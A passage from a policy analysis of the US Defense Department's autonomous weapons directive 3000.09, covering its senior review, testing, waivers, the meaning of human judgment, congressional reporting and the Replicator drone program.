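(The fielding list still has seven conditions because it treats human judgment, training and controls separately.)

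On most subjects, the first approval requires a plan and the second requires evidence. Before formal development, the Army might show the officials a screen where the operator draws the search box, sets the time limit and chooses the type of target. Before fielding, it would need to show that trained crews can use that screen properly and understand what the drone will do by itself. The 2023 text also tells the officials to judge the design against the way the military plans to use it. Scharre explains that this was added because how a weapon is used can affect its safety and even its lawfulness.

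If the drone cannot finish within the limits on time and area, it must either end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. Suppose the hour runs out before the drone has found a tank. If the enemy is jamming its link, it cannot get that input, so it has to stop.

The 2023 text added the condition on non-targets. For the drone, non-targets would include tractors, buses and any T-72s that belong to a friendly army. Scharre considers the addition important because much of the concern about autonomous weapons is that they will attack something other than the intended target.

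But the fielding list has no separate condition on non-targets, or on time and area. The drafters may have expected testing to cover both. The directive's general policy requires tests to provide sufficient confidence that engagements stay within their limits, and the tests before fielding must be consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. Even so, it's odd that the officials must ask specifically about tractors and buses when the drone is a design but not when it is a finished weapon. If the Army bought the drone ready-made and went only through the review before fielding, the officials might never have to ask.

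The AI conditions refer to five principles the department adopted in 2020: its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Traceability could be difficult to achieve for this drone because the relevant people must have an appropriate understanding of how its AI works. Scharre notes that deep neural networks, the kind of software behind modern image recognition, are often opaque and hard to explain.

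The "governable" principle is harder to apply. It calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways, but Horowitz gives a missile that nobody can overrule after launch as an example of a weapon that satisfies the directive's standard of human judgment. Such a missile might meet the principle by ending its own search when something goes wrong, or it might be enough that commanders can stop launching more of them. The directive does not specify which reading is right, so the reviewers would have to decide.

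Every new US weapon needs a legal review to determine whether it is consistent with domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. For weapons that need the two senior approvals, three senior officials must also verify that a preliminary review has been completed before formal development and a full review before fielding.

### Testing before and after fielding

The testing rules in Section 3 of the directive apply even to exempt weapons, whatever procurement route the service uses. Developers must check that the hardware and software meet their specifications and do the intended job. The weapon must then go through realistic tests against an enemy who adapts.

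For the searching drone, realistic tests might involve decoys, burnt-out tanks, smoke, jamming and farm machinery. Testers must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning things the drone does that nobody designed it to do, and must repeatedly test its defenses against hacking. If the drone uses AI, the tests must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram its algorithms on new input data. This matters because an enemy who learns what the drone looks for will start to hide or fake it.

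Testing continues after the drone passes its initial operational tests. Engineers must check that later changes have not weakened any critical safety feature, and they must identify any new "operating states", which are conditions the system can be in, such as searching, tracking a target or attacking. The directive uses the term "state transition matrix" for a table of which states can lead to which others. Suppose an update lets the drone resume its search after losing its link, when previously it could only abort. This adds a new transition between existing states, which may require new operational tests of the whole system.

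The 2012 text prescribed regression testing, in which engineers rerun checks after each software change to see whether anything that used to work has broken. The 2023 text calls for the best means available to the department, with automated tools whenever feasible. Scharre welcomes this flexibility because the technology moves quickly. However, the new text also puts more of the retesting under the direction of the department's head of operational testing, so retesting depends more on how well staffed that office is (the department cut the office back in 2025).

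A retested drone needs a new senior review only if a change takes it outside what the three officials approved earlier, so a lot depends on how broadly they wrote that approval. Adding another model of tank might require a new review if they had approved the drone for attacking T-72s in open desert, but might not if they had approved it for attacking armored vehicles in any thinly populated area.

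The rule refers to modified versions, so it's unclear whether it covers a drone that stays the same while the enemy changes tactics. If the other side started parking tractors under tank-shaped covers, the monitoring system should detect the change and the Army might have to run more tests, but the results might not reach the three officials. This seems to be a weak point for image-recognition software, because its performance can fall even when its code hasn't changed.

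### The working group

The 2012 directive described a review but did not explain how to start one. Under the Department of Defense's 2023 version, the services send requests to the under secretary for policy, and a new Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group helps with those requests. The under secretary for policy assigns the group's chair. Its other members represent the two under secretaries who each take part in one stage of the review, the department's top lawyer, its AI office, its operational testing office and several parts of the Joint Staff, including the Chairman's legal counsel. All members must be federal employees or active-duty service members, which excludes contractors.

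The group advises the three officials, who make the decision. It helps them consider the department's various interests, and it can warn a service about problems the reviewers are likely to raise. Breaking Defense incorrectly reported in January 2023 that the senior review would "come in the form of" the working group, but the same article quotes Horowitz explaining that senior officials still make the decision and that the group's job is to "put the paper package together".

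That job still carries some influence, because busy officials will often rely on the package. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the group seemed useful because the issues are complex and technical, but that a lot would depend on who sat on it. The Army, Navy and Air Force have no seats, which gives the group some distance from the service that wants the weapon. The group also has no members from outside the government, so a test failure that the whole department would rather overlook might get little attention.

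Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the clearer procedure would give "a green light to commanders and project managers", because they now know which criteria they have to satisfy. A service that knows the requirements in advance is more likely to start a program that needs approval. Kahn and Horowitz would count this as a success, since both complain that confusion about the old directive held back weapons it allowed.

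### How much failure is acceptable

The directive repeatedly requires the department to "minimize" the probability and consequences of failures. The 2023 glossary defines this as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which differs from the ordinary meaning of making failures as rare and harmless as possible. Minimizing failure does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets.

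To illustrate the difference with made-up numbers, suppose that on a strict setting the drone attacks 60 of every 100 enemy tanks it passes and mistakes one tractor in 10,000 for a tank. On a looser setting, it attacks 90 of every 100 tanks and mistakes one tractor in 1,000. A drone that never fired would be the safest, but it would be useless. Under the glossary's definition, the officials can approve the looser setting if the mission needs it and they consider the extra risk to tractor drivers acceptable.

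Some definition of this kind is unavoidable, because every weapon that works can hit the wrong thing. But this one rules out only the extreme demand that a weapon never fire. It doesn't settle whether the Army must choose the strict setting when 60 tanks would be nearly as good as 90. The directive also gives no number for acceptable risk. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", which Scharre expects will help answer how safe an autonomous weapon needs to be. Until the department sets such a threshold for a weapon like this drone, the three officials decide how much risk is acceptable.

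The broad definition of failure makes the standard stricter in one respect. The definition includes human error, confusing controls, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations, as well as broken parts and bad code. The Army could not excuse an attack on a bus by arguing that the software worked and the operator misread the screen.

### The waiver

In cases of "urgent military need", the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the whole senior review. The waiver covers the requirements of Section 4 and paragraph 1.2.c, which contain the two approvals and the seven conditions at each stage. Any of the three under secretaries involved in the reviews, or the Vice Chairman, may request a waiver.

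The new text changes "and" to "or" in the list of officials who can make the request. Scharre concludes that, in theory, any one of them can now make it without the others' agreement. If the under secretary for policy refused to approve the searching drone, the Vice Chairman could go alone to the Deputy Secretary.

A waiver does not lift the rest of the directive. The Army would still have to:

- design the drone so that people can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment
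- keep its engagements within limits of time and area
- test it under Section 3
- train its operators and certify that training
- carry out a legal review under paragraph 2.9.c.

The Department of Defense's 2023 waiver does not expressly preserve legal review, although the 2012 waiver did. The Deputy Secretary still cannot waive legal review altogether, because the duty in paragraph 2.9.c lies outside the passages that the waiver covers. But the waiver does remove the requirement that senior officials verify the review, and the requirement to finish a preliminary review before formal development. The service that wants the drone would then be mainly responsible for the legal check.

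The same is true of most of the other duties. The Army must still test the drone properly, but the three officials no longer have to confirm that it did. The testing office could still approve test plans for major programs and others it oversees, but these might not include a small, urgent purchase.

An emergency exception is reasonable, because soldiers under attack shouldn't have to wait for signatures on a weapon that could save them. But the waiver has too few limits. The directive does not define urgent military need, set an expiry date for waivers or require a full review after the emergency. Human Rights Watch urged the department to limit the use of waivers and to make its reviews transparent. An expiry date would be an easy first step, because it would let the Army send the drone to war quickly without permanently avoiding the review.

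### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The standard of human judgment is the first condition at both stages and the hardest to define. The US government explains it most fully in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the UN weapons talks in Geneva. The paper describes the 2012 directive, but a 2024 US submission to the UN, written under the 2023 version, repeats the explanation almost word for word.

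According to the 2018 paper, the appropriate level of human judgment can differ even between functions of the same weapon, and less human involvement is sometimes more appropriate, such as when a ship's gun fires at incoming missiles. The paper also distinguishes judgment from control. An operator might control every part of a weapon yet exercise little judgment if they only press a button "reflexively" to approve the strikes it recommends. Automation can also give a person more time to understand the wider situation.

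This is a good argument against treating a human click as a safeguard, but it applies equally to the weapons that the directive exempts from senior review. A semi-autonomous weapon whose operator approves every suggested target without looking would fall short of the government's own idea of judgment. The directive's standard covers that weapon too, but no senior official has to check whether the weapon meets it.

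For weapons that need review, the government holds that people exercise judgment when they decide to use the weapon in particular circumstances. One use of autonomy listed in *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) is attacking specific targets that the operator did not know about when activating the weapon. The 2018 paper gives the example of a weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex, and compares this to artillery fire on an area that is itself a lawful target. According to the paper, letting a weapon "select" a target in this sense does not hand the decision to a machine, and the commander makes the legal judgments and remains responsible for the result.

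Whether a commander's judgment is sound depends on where the searching drone is used. In an empty desert where only the enemy has T-72s, a commander who picks the box and the hour has made an informed decision about what the drone will hit. In a war like the one in Ukraine, where both armies use T-72s, the same choice with the same drone and controls would be reckless because it could kill friendly crews. The officials would therefore need to approve the drone for stated conditions, and commanders would need to stay within them.

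Judgment can also go out of date. The 2018 paper points out that an attack on an authorized target can still be unintended if the facts have changed since the authorization, for example because the two sides have agreed to a ceasefire. The time limit is meant to reduce this risk, but with a one-hour limit, a drone that nobody can recall might still attack based on a decision nearly an hour old.

The US government has offered more detailed guidance elsewhere. The 2024 submission by the United States summarizes draft articles, proposed with six allies, that would allow a combatant to rely on an autonomous function only in good faith and with due diligence. Whether that reliance is lawful may depend on how well the function should perform, what alternatives exist and how urgent the situation is. It would be sensible for a reviewer to consider these factors for the drone, but they come from an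 interpretation of the law of war and do not appear in the directive.

### The Human Rights Watch critique and the replies

Human Rights Watch objected in 2023 that neither version of the directive makes clear what an appropriate level of judgment is or who determines it. The organization prefers "meaningful human control", the phrase more common in international discussions, arguing that "control" includes both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. It also criticized the department for deleting "control" from several passages. An unnamed defense official replied that the word had raised questions about what it meant and how it differed from judgment.

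For a weapon that needs review, the three senior officials determine the required level of human judgment when they verify that the weapon meets this condition. For an exempt weapon, the directive assigns the decision to nobody, and the service that builds the weapon will largely make it. Human Rights Watch is right that the text does not define the level.

Human Rights Watch's objection to the new definition of an unintended engagement is weaker, because its quotation of that definition omits a clause that includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage". The 2012 text defined an unintended engagement by the damage that force caused to unintended targets, whereas the 2023 text refers to the use of force against them. Human Rights Watch feared that the department would no longer try to prevent unintended harm to civilian infrastructure. Under the omitted clause, if the drone hit the right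 tank but the explosion killed an unacceptable number of people in a nearby clinic, that would still be an unintended engagement.

Scharre published his notes shortly before the critique, so they don't respond to it directly, but they cover much of the same ground. He points to additions that make the review more demanding, such as the conditions on geography and non-targets. These additions limit what the drone can do even without agreement on how much judgment is appropriate.

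Kahn answers a different part of the campaigners' case, arguing that outright bans risk missing the differences between technologies, which would leave the most common military uses of autonomy uncovered and give states loopholes. That may be a reason to prefer review to a ban, but it does not show that the review's standard is clear enough.

Horowitz comes closest to saying what the standard requires. He describes it as requiring an informed human decision before the use of force, and suggests as a rule of thumb that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to imagine an autonomous weapon working well without reducing human accountability. He can imagine a future uncrewed aircraft that hunts enemy bombers by itself after a commander authorizes the mission. An autonomous tank would probably need more human oversight and narrower missions because it would meet a much wider variety of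 situations and targets. By this reasoning, the searching drone might meet the standard in an empty desert but not in a town.

Horowitz rejects "meaningful human control" because, like the loop phrase, it implies more supervision than ordinary guided weapons get. That objection holds if control means watching the weapon until it hits, but it is less convincing if control only means that a person chooses the target and the missile steers itself there. Horowitz and Human Rights Watch disagree mainly about weapons like the drone, which find their own targets after launch. Horowitz thinks a well-informed decision to launch can be enough, while Human Rights Watch wants a person to keep control over what the weapon attacks.

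A flexible standard can still have a minimum. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asks Congress to set a legal minimum for human involvement in lethal decisions. A modest minimum might require the person who activates a weapon to know what it is likely to mistake for a target and whether any such things are in the area. The captain of a ship under missile attack could usually meet that requirement before switching the Phalanx to automatic fire. A commander sending the drone into an empty desert could also meet it, but one who knew only that there were tanks somewhere in the box could not.

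## What is known about how the review has been used

The Defense Department does not appear to have publicly identified any weapon that has gone through the senior review. It last gave a clear answer in March 2019, more than six years after the directive was issued, when a spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review" (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

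### The public record since 2019

For a few years, other accounts agreed with the spokesperson. In April 2021, the Congressional Research Service reported that the department had no lethal autonomous weapons in its inventory, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 report by the Government Accountability Office. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, wrote for CSIS in 2022 that "no DOD organization has even tried" to get a weapon through the review.

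On 30 January 2023, five days after the new text took effect, the department briefed groups affiliated with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. According to Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons*, the campaign's founding coordinator, Mary Wareham, said that the groups asked how the department had used the review and that it replied it couldn't comment on specific weapons. In 2019, however, the spokesperson had answered much the same question without naming a weapon.

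The department came closest to a disclosure that August, when a senior department expert on autonomy, whom DefenseScoop did not name, said that it had started the review process and was putting the rigor of the new text into practice, but that the subject was "not unclassified". This could mean that a weapon was under review, or only that the new working group was operating, which would fit Horowitz's remark earlier that summer about "lots of conversations" on different systems. A Pentagon spokesperson later refused to add anything about past or current reviews and gave no explicit reason.

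*Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that in November 2023 a Defense Department spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon. A year later, DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024) still described officials as "tight-lipped" about which weapons had gone through the review and what the results were.

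The Congressional Research Service has become more cautious about saying whether the United States has lethal autonomous weapons. In May 2023, it wrote in a primer that the country "does not currently have" them. The January 2025 edition says "not known to currently have", and the March 2026 edition says only that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country is developing such weapons or has already developed them. The change might reflect new weapons, but it might equally reflect an analyst who could no longer get a firm answer. These statements exclude supervised weapons such as the Phalanx, which the primer puts in a separate category.

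The department has a fair reason not to discuss particular weapons, since confirming a review could help an enemy learn what to prepare for. That reason is much weaker for a count of approvals and refusals that names no weapons.

### Why there were no reviews by 2019

Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed a review. The directive exempts defenses such as the Phalanx and Patriot, and the review does not cover lab work or field experiments. Even in early 2023, the most advanced autonomous weapons programs, such as the Navy's Sea Hunter ship, were still experimental, according to Breaking Defense. GAO found in 2022 that most of the Defense Department's AI work for warfighting was still in research and development. Program plans from before 2019 could confirm this explanation if none included a weapon that chose its own targets and fell outside the exemptions.

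The services may also have designed weapons to stay exempt, for example by leaving the choice of target to an operator. The directive would then have shaped what the military built even though nobody used the review. To show this, a researcher would need something like an early design with an autonomous mode that the service later removed, or a memo giving the review as the reason for leaving the decision to an operator. The exemption records that the directive has required since 2023 might reveal this for newer weapons, but they don't cover the years before 2019.

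Another possibility is that the prospect of a review deterred people from proposing autonomous weapons. The Army colonel who said in 2021 that the military had no authority to take the human out of the loop was in charge of requirements for defenses against small drones. If people in posts like that believed the same thing a few years earlier, they would not have asked for an autonomous weapon, and no proposal would have reached the reviewers. Other officers may have understood the policy and decided that getting three senior signatures was not worth the trouble. Interviews with program staff could distinguish these two groups, as could a count of requests since 2023, because a clearer text should prompt requests from people who had misread the old one but not from those who found the review too much work.

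The department could also have waived reviews. Breaking Defense points out that this would fit the 2019 statement, since a weapon with a waiver is not "required" to undergo review. At the time, Congress did not require the department to report waivers, so one could have gone unnoticed. A dated list of waivers would show whether the department had granted any by then.

The statement is less consistent with secret reviews, because the spokesperson said "no weapon" and made no exception for classified programs. If the department had wanted to hide a review, it could have declined to comment, as it did four years later.

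A shortage of weapons ready for review, together with some deterrence, probably explains most of the record up to 2019. No public evidence points to a waiver. But the statement is more than seven years old, and it is poor evidence of what the department has done since, because software has improved greatly and the department has had the war in Ukraine to learn from.

### A green light or a demanding check

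Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense after the 2023 reissue thought the new text made autonomous weapons easier to approve. Klare saw it as a green light, and Scharre said it was "putting in place the mechanics" that the old directive had lacked. Wareham was more critical, saying "It's not a policy of self-restraint".

Kallenborn gave the example of a robot dog that carries supplies in enemy territory. Under the new exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, the Army could give the dog an autonomous cannon without senior review and approval. If the dog wandered near an enemy tank formation, it could open fire, even though the tanks would have people inside. An operator would still have to supervise it, but the example shows how broadly a service might interpret "defending".

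Allen, writing for CSIS about the 2012 text, described the review as "incredibly rigorous". A proposed weapon needed considerable evidence on each of 11 requirements, as well as the three signatures. Engineers have to retrain machine-learning software as conditions change, and Allen worried that requiring a new review each time could make a formidable barrier insurmountable. Allen suggested that the reviewers approve the process for retraining and testing the software, and list in advance which new features would need another review. The 2023 text addresses this only in part, because it exempts minor updates without defining which changes are substantial enough to need a new review.

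These readings are compatible, because the review's requirements can be both clear and demanding. Everyone quoted here agrees that the directive permits autonomous weapons. They disagree about whether the review keeps many of those weapons from going ahead, and neither side has good evidence on that.

Allen says that perhaps the strongest proof of the review's rigor is that no one had tried to get a weapon through it. But the same article quotes two senior officers who wrongly believed that policy required a human decision. People who think a weapon is forbidden won't apply for permission to build it, however easy the review is, so the lack of applications is weak evidence of rigor. The reading of the reissued directive as a green light was a forecast, made within weeks of its release, of how program managers would respond. If it was right, requests should have risen after January 2023. If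 the review is also a serious check, officials should have refused some weapons or sent them back for changes. The department hasn't published the number of requests or the number of weapons refused or sent back.

### What the department must report to Congress

Congress has responded to this silence by adding three reporting requirements to its annual defense authorization acts. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces their wording in *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* (2023), *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* and *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*.

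| Act | Section | What the defense committees must receive | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2024 | 251 | A briefing on any change to the directive and the reasons for it | Within 30 days after the change |
| Fiscal year 2025 | 1066 | Lists of lethal autonomous weapons that officials have approved, excused by waiver, not yet finished reviewing, or declined to approve | By 31 December 2025, then every year until the end of 2029 |
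| Fiscal year 2026 | 1061 | Written notice of any waiver, with its rationale, the weapon or technology it covers and its expected duration | Within 30 days after the waiver |

The annual lists are the most useful of these for understanding how the review works in practice. The first report had to cover "all relevant time periods, as determined by the Secretary", so the Secretary could have started it in 2012 or much later. If it went back to 2012, the committees should now know whether the department waived any reviews, or secretly carried any out, before 2019.

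The public may not learn the answer either way, because section 1066 does not require anyone to publish the reports. They go to the defense committees in unclassified form, but may include a classified annex. No copy of the first report appears to be public. The Congressional Research Service described the reporting requirement in March 2026, almost three months after the deadline, but gave no figures.

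Section 1066 also does not require the lists to include exempt weapons or proposals that a service dropped before asking for a review. Congress could therefore receive four empty lists and still not know whether the services had designed weapons to avoid the review, dropped their proposals or had nothing to submit. The section does not define "lethal autonomous weapon systems" either. The department could leave out a supervised weapon that needed senior approval because it attacks people, if it used the term as the Congressional Research Service does.

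The 2026 act closed one gap in these lists by adding legal reviews. If lawyers reject a weapon before it reaches the three senior officials, the department should now report it as not approved.

The requirement to notify Congress of waivers is stronger in some respects. It has no end date, and Congress made it a permanent part of the US Code (CustomsMobile, *10 USC 130g*, 2025). But Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, identify a weakness. The department must state how long it expects a waiver to last, but it does not have to tell Congress if it extends the waiver. A waiver from an earlier year might not appear in later annual reports, because each report covers only the period since the last one. Basumallik and colleagues recommend a notice whenever a waiver outlasts its expected duration, and regular updates on waivers with no end date. These would take little work to produce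 and would make it harder for an emergency exception to become permanent.

The duties could also weaken if the department reorganizes its rules. The notice of waivers applies to the directive "or any successor directive", but the duty to brief Congress on changes mentions only Directive 3000.09. If the department moved the review procedure into a lower-ranking document, it could argue that later changes to that document did not require a briefing. Section 1066 uses the safer wording "any successor document".

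All three duties take effect after the department has acted. Congress can object to a waiver, question officials or cut a program's funding, but it has no vote on the waiver. The committees may not hear about it for up to 30 days, and in an urgent operation the military might already have used the weapon by then.

### Cuts to the testing office

The quality of the tests limits how well informed the three officials can be. The department's operational testing office oversees many of those tests, and it has shrunk since the 2023 version of the directive gave it more control over retesting.

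In May 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. In 2026, the Pentagon's budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today. Congress sets the final budget, so the funding cut might not happen in full.

The cuts do not change the conditions for approval, but 46 people have to choose which programs to examine closely, and autonomous weapons take more work to test than most weapons. Reviews could slow down, or the officials could rely more on tests that the service buying the weapon has planned and interpreted itself. The second seems more likely because the department is trying to field weapons quickly.

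Written policy does little to make up for a smaller office. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that the Government Accountability Office criticized the department's testing rules in December 2025. Two department-wide policies did not describe specific processes for applying leading practices to tests, and the individual services' policies generally added nothing.

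The department is also short of people who know its AI principles, which the senior officials must consider at both stages. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office. The division that helps teach the department's responsible AI guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but had filled only three posts by February 2026. The auditors surveyed ten officials, each involved with a different AI project, including some that identify targets. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

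Some of those projects were at an early stage, and the survey did not establish that any of them needed senior review. But before the military fields an autonomous weapon that does need it, the three officials must verify that there is a system to monitor changes that could cause failures. If a project's staff cannot say who will do the monitoring, the officials will need someone with the time and expertise to find out.

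## How Replicator bought autonomous systems and what it delivered

Replicator delivered hundreds of drones by its August 2025 deadline, not the "multiple thousands" Hicks had promised. The drones the department has named probably did not need the senior review, and according to public accounts, the delay was mostly due to unfinished designs, slow production and software problems.

### How the program worked

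Replicator began without its own budget line. In a September 2023 speech, Hicks said it would use the department's existing money and legal powers, according to DefenseScoop's *Hicks shares new details on DOD’s vision for Replicator autonomous systems* (2023). The services were already developing cheap drones, and senior officials would pick promising projects and remove whatever was delaying them. Hicks told the Defense Writers Group (2023) that the obstacle might be a manufacturing process, a software design or the formal requirements. Officials would not intervene in projects that were on schedule.

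A new group, the Deputy's Innovation Steering Group, oversaw the effort. Hicks chaired it jointly with Admiral Christopher Grady, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, with support from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies. Under the directive, Grady was also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon, and Hicks could waive the review. A Replicator weapon that needed approval would therefore have easily gotten senior attention. But one of its reviewers would also have been responsible for delivering thousands of drones by a public deadline, so there is reason to doubt the review would have been independent.

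Hicks wanted systems that companies could build quickly and in quantity, and that would make the most difference to Indo-Pacific Command, which would fight any war with China. The program considered air, land, sea and space systems but set no quota for each. It left out the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside piloted fighters, because they are too expensive to lose routinely.

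Aditi Kumar, then the Defense Innovation Unit's second-in-command, said at an event transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *Replicator and Beyond* (2025) that the program backed both proven and unproven products. The Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, was already in use in Ukraine, but Kumar recalled that its maker was still producing it in single digits. Other products came from newer companies that might not produce large numbers by the deadline. Kumar thought these were worth backing because they would give the department more suppliers in the long run.

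The services did most of the buying. The Defense Innovation Unit helped with a fast contracting method called a commercial solutions opening, in which the government describes a problem and companies propose products to solve it. *Implementing the Department of Defense Replicator Initiative* (Defense Innovation Unit, 2023) announced one for uncrewed systems. T.S. Allen, who directed the first phase of Replicator, told the Brookings audience that the Navy obtained uncrewed boats this way, along with software to help them communicate and swarm. Hicks also pointed to existing fast routes for software and for products that need little further development. Using a fast contract does not exempt a weapon from the directive.

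The Congressional Research Service reports that the department asked to move $300 million from other programs in fiscal year 2023, secured $200 million for 2024 and requested $500 million for 2025. These add up to the $1 billion price that Aviation Week's *Hicks* gave in August 2024. According to Kumar, much of the first money came from the military services' projects that were not going to spend their budgets in time. Hicks said "the money is in the programs," which makes the full cost harder to establish.

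Hicks expected each system to cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. At $200,000 each, $1 billion would buy 5,000 drones and leave nothing for software, training or tests. The budget could therefore pay for "multiple thousands" only if most of the drones were cheaper than that or the services added their own money.

The program also kept many of its choices secret so that China would have to guess what it was facing. Some members of Congress complained that they could not get enough information. Hicks replied in August 2024 that the department had given nearly 40 briefings on Capitol Hill since the previous October, according to Breaking Defense. Because of the secrecy, outside accounts of Replicator and the directive cover only the systems the department was willing to name, which may not include the most autonomous ones.

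### The named systems and their probable classes

The department has confirmed four drones by name: the Switchblade 600, the Altius-600, the Ghost-X and the C-100. The Congressional Research Service also lists the Dive-LD, an underwater vehicle that the department reportedly selected. T.S. Allen also described work on uncrewed boats and on the Air Force's Enterprise Test Vehicle, a project to make long-range strikes cheaper.

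The department has not published how it categorized any of these systems under the directive. The last column of this table is an inference from the systems' public descriptions and the directive's 2023 text.

| System | Main use | What a person probably still decides | Probable class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 (AeroVironment) | Attacking tanks and other targets | Which target to hit | Semi-autonomous, so exempt from senior review |
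| Altius-600 (Anduril) | Reconnaissance or attack, depending on what it carries | Whether to attack | Semi-autonomous and exempt if armed; excluded from the directive if unarmed |
| Ghost-X (Anduril) and C-100 (Performance Drone Works) | Reconnaissance | Where to look, and what to do about anything the drone finds | Excluded while unarmed |
| Dive-LD (Anduril) | Long underwater missions | Where to go and what to do there | Excluded while unarmed |
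| Enterprise Test Vehicle | Long-range strike, still in development | Probably the target, before launch | Semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that a person has selected |
| Uncrewed boats | Not fully public | Unclear | Excluded if unarmed; otherwise it depends on who selects the targets |

The Altius-600, whose attack version went to the Marine Corps, has the least certain classification of the four confirmed drones. The company has said that an operator makes the final decision to attack, and the classification depends on whether that is true.

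More capable software does not always change a weapon's class. T.S. Allen expects cheap attack drones to carry chips that can steer them into a tank's track, where the armor is weak. In Ukraine, skilled pilots do this by hand. If the operator has picked the tank, the drone remains semi-autonomous, because the software selects only where on the tank to hit.

In November 2024, Hicks announced a second group of purchases, which included air and sea systems and "integrated software enablers" (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Announces Additional Replicator All-Domain Attritable Autonomous*, 2024). The department chose seven companies for two software efforts. One aimed to keep drones and their operators connected when an enemy jams or breaks the links between them. This software does not select targets, and it could make human supervision easier because an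 operator who is still connected can call off an attack.

The other software effort aimed to let drones of different types work as a team. For example, one drone might find an air defense radar, another might jam it, and a third might destroy it. Like a single drone, the team would need senior approval if it chose its own targets instead of attacking a group of targets that an operator had selected.

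This teaming software is the part of Replicator most likely to have needed the review, based on what is publicly known. According to the Congressional Research Service, one official said the second group's software was meant to help systems collaborate "to create lethal effects" against varied and changing threats. But it may not have been ready for review, and experiments with such software do not need senior approval. Kumar said in August 2025 that the department was still testing such software in increasingly complex exercises, and that coordination became much harder above about 30 drones.

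### What officials said about Replicator and the directive

In the September 2023 speech, Hicks said that Replicator's systems were "not synonymous" with weapons and that people would remain responsible for the use of force. She also said that the military had used autonomy in weapons for decades, in defenses such as Phalanx and Aegis. These statements were accurate but left open whether Replicator would buy any autonomous weapons.

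In a March 2024 letter that Public Citizen (2024) published, fourteen advocacy groups asked the Defense Department to oppose autonomous weapons altogether or, failing that, to state clearly that Replicator would not use them. The groups argued that networks of drones would behave less predictably than single drones and that ambiguity about US plans could start an arms race. The department does not appear to have said that Replicator would exclude autonomous weapons. That commitment would have held Replicator to a stricter rule than the directive sets for any other program.

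No Replicator system is publicly known to have gone through the senior review or received a waiver. Soon after the program began, the Pentagon refused to discuss particular reviews with DefenseScoop.

Bajak reported for the Associated Press in November 2023 that Replicator was expected to speed up "hard decisions" about which AI was trustworthy enough to deploy, including in weapons. Scientists, industry experts and Pentagon officials largely agreed that the United States would have fully autonomous lethal weapons within a few years. Experts expected faster data processing and communication between machines to leave people in supervisory roles, especially if the military used swarms. At the time, though, the department's AI mostly helped people understand what was happening in a war, the robotics researcher and former Navy fighter pilot Missy Cummings told Bajak.

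If Replicator did force those decisions, the department made them in secret. It could buy the named drones in bulk without deciding when a machine may choose its own targets. In August 2025, two years after the initiative began, the Brookings moderator asked Kumar, a former Replicator leader, about possibilities for the next decade, such as a mesh of drones shooting down North Korean artillery shells over Seoul. Kumar thought the technology was feasible but expected the slowest part to be the organizational work still ahead, including working through the autonomy directive and deciding where human judgment was appropriate.

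### Hundreds of drones instead of thousands

Hicks had told reporters to judge Replicator by whether the department fielded thousands of systems within 18 to 24 months. By August 2024, the first units had finished training and were using their new drones, according to Defense Daily's *First Units Using Initial Replicator Systems Now* (2024). Hicks said then that the program was on track, but it missed the goal by a wide margin.

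The best public count comes from T.S. Allen, who appears to be the former official behind the Congressional Research Service's figure of "hundreds". He told the Brookings audience that when he left, a couple of months before the deadline, Replicator had delivered hundreds of drones and had thousands more on contract. The number could have risen in the remaining weeks, but The Washington Times (2025) also put the total in the hundreds that November and noted that the exact figure was classified. The Belfer Center's *Is Replicator Replicable?* (September 2025) cites the Defense Innovation Unit as saying it was on track to deliver the planned quantity. Perhaps the unit was counting systems that were on order but not yet delivered.

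A commentary in Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) blames the shortfall on several problems:

- Many of the candidate systems were unfinished or existed only as concepts.
- The chosen drones had persistent technical faults and did not work well with existing command systems.
- They cost too much and took too long to build in large numbers.
- The program failed to obtain software that could command large, mixed swarms.
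- Without its own budget line, officials had to keep moving money from elsewhere, which frustrated Congress.

People who worked on Replicator confirm parts of this. Kumar said the team concentrated on hardware after Hicks announced the goal and should have thought about software earlier. T.S. Allen said the department's data on drones was so scattered that the team spent about six months collecting it before companies could use it to develop autonomy. The department did not choose its seven software companies until November 2024, nine months before the deadline. Some smaller suppliers had no cybersecurity framework. Current and former officials told the Washington Times about turf wars inside the Pentagon, and some established defense contractors thought the Defense Innovation Unit favored Silicon Valley start-ups.

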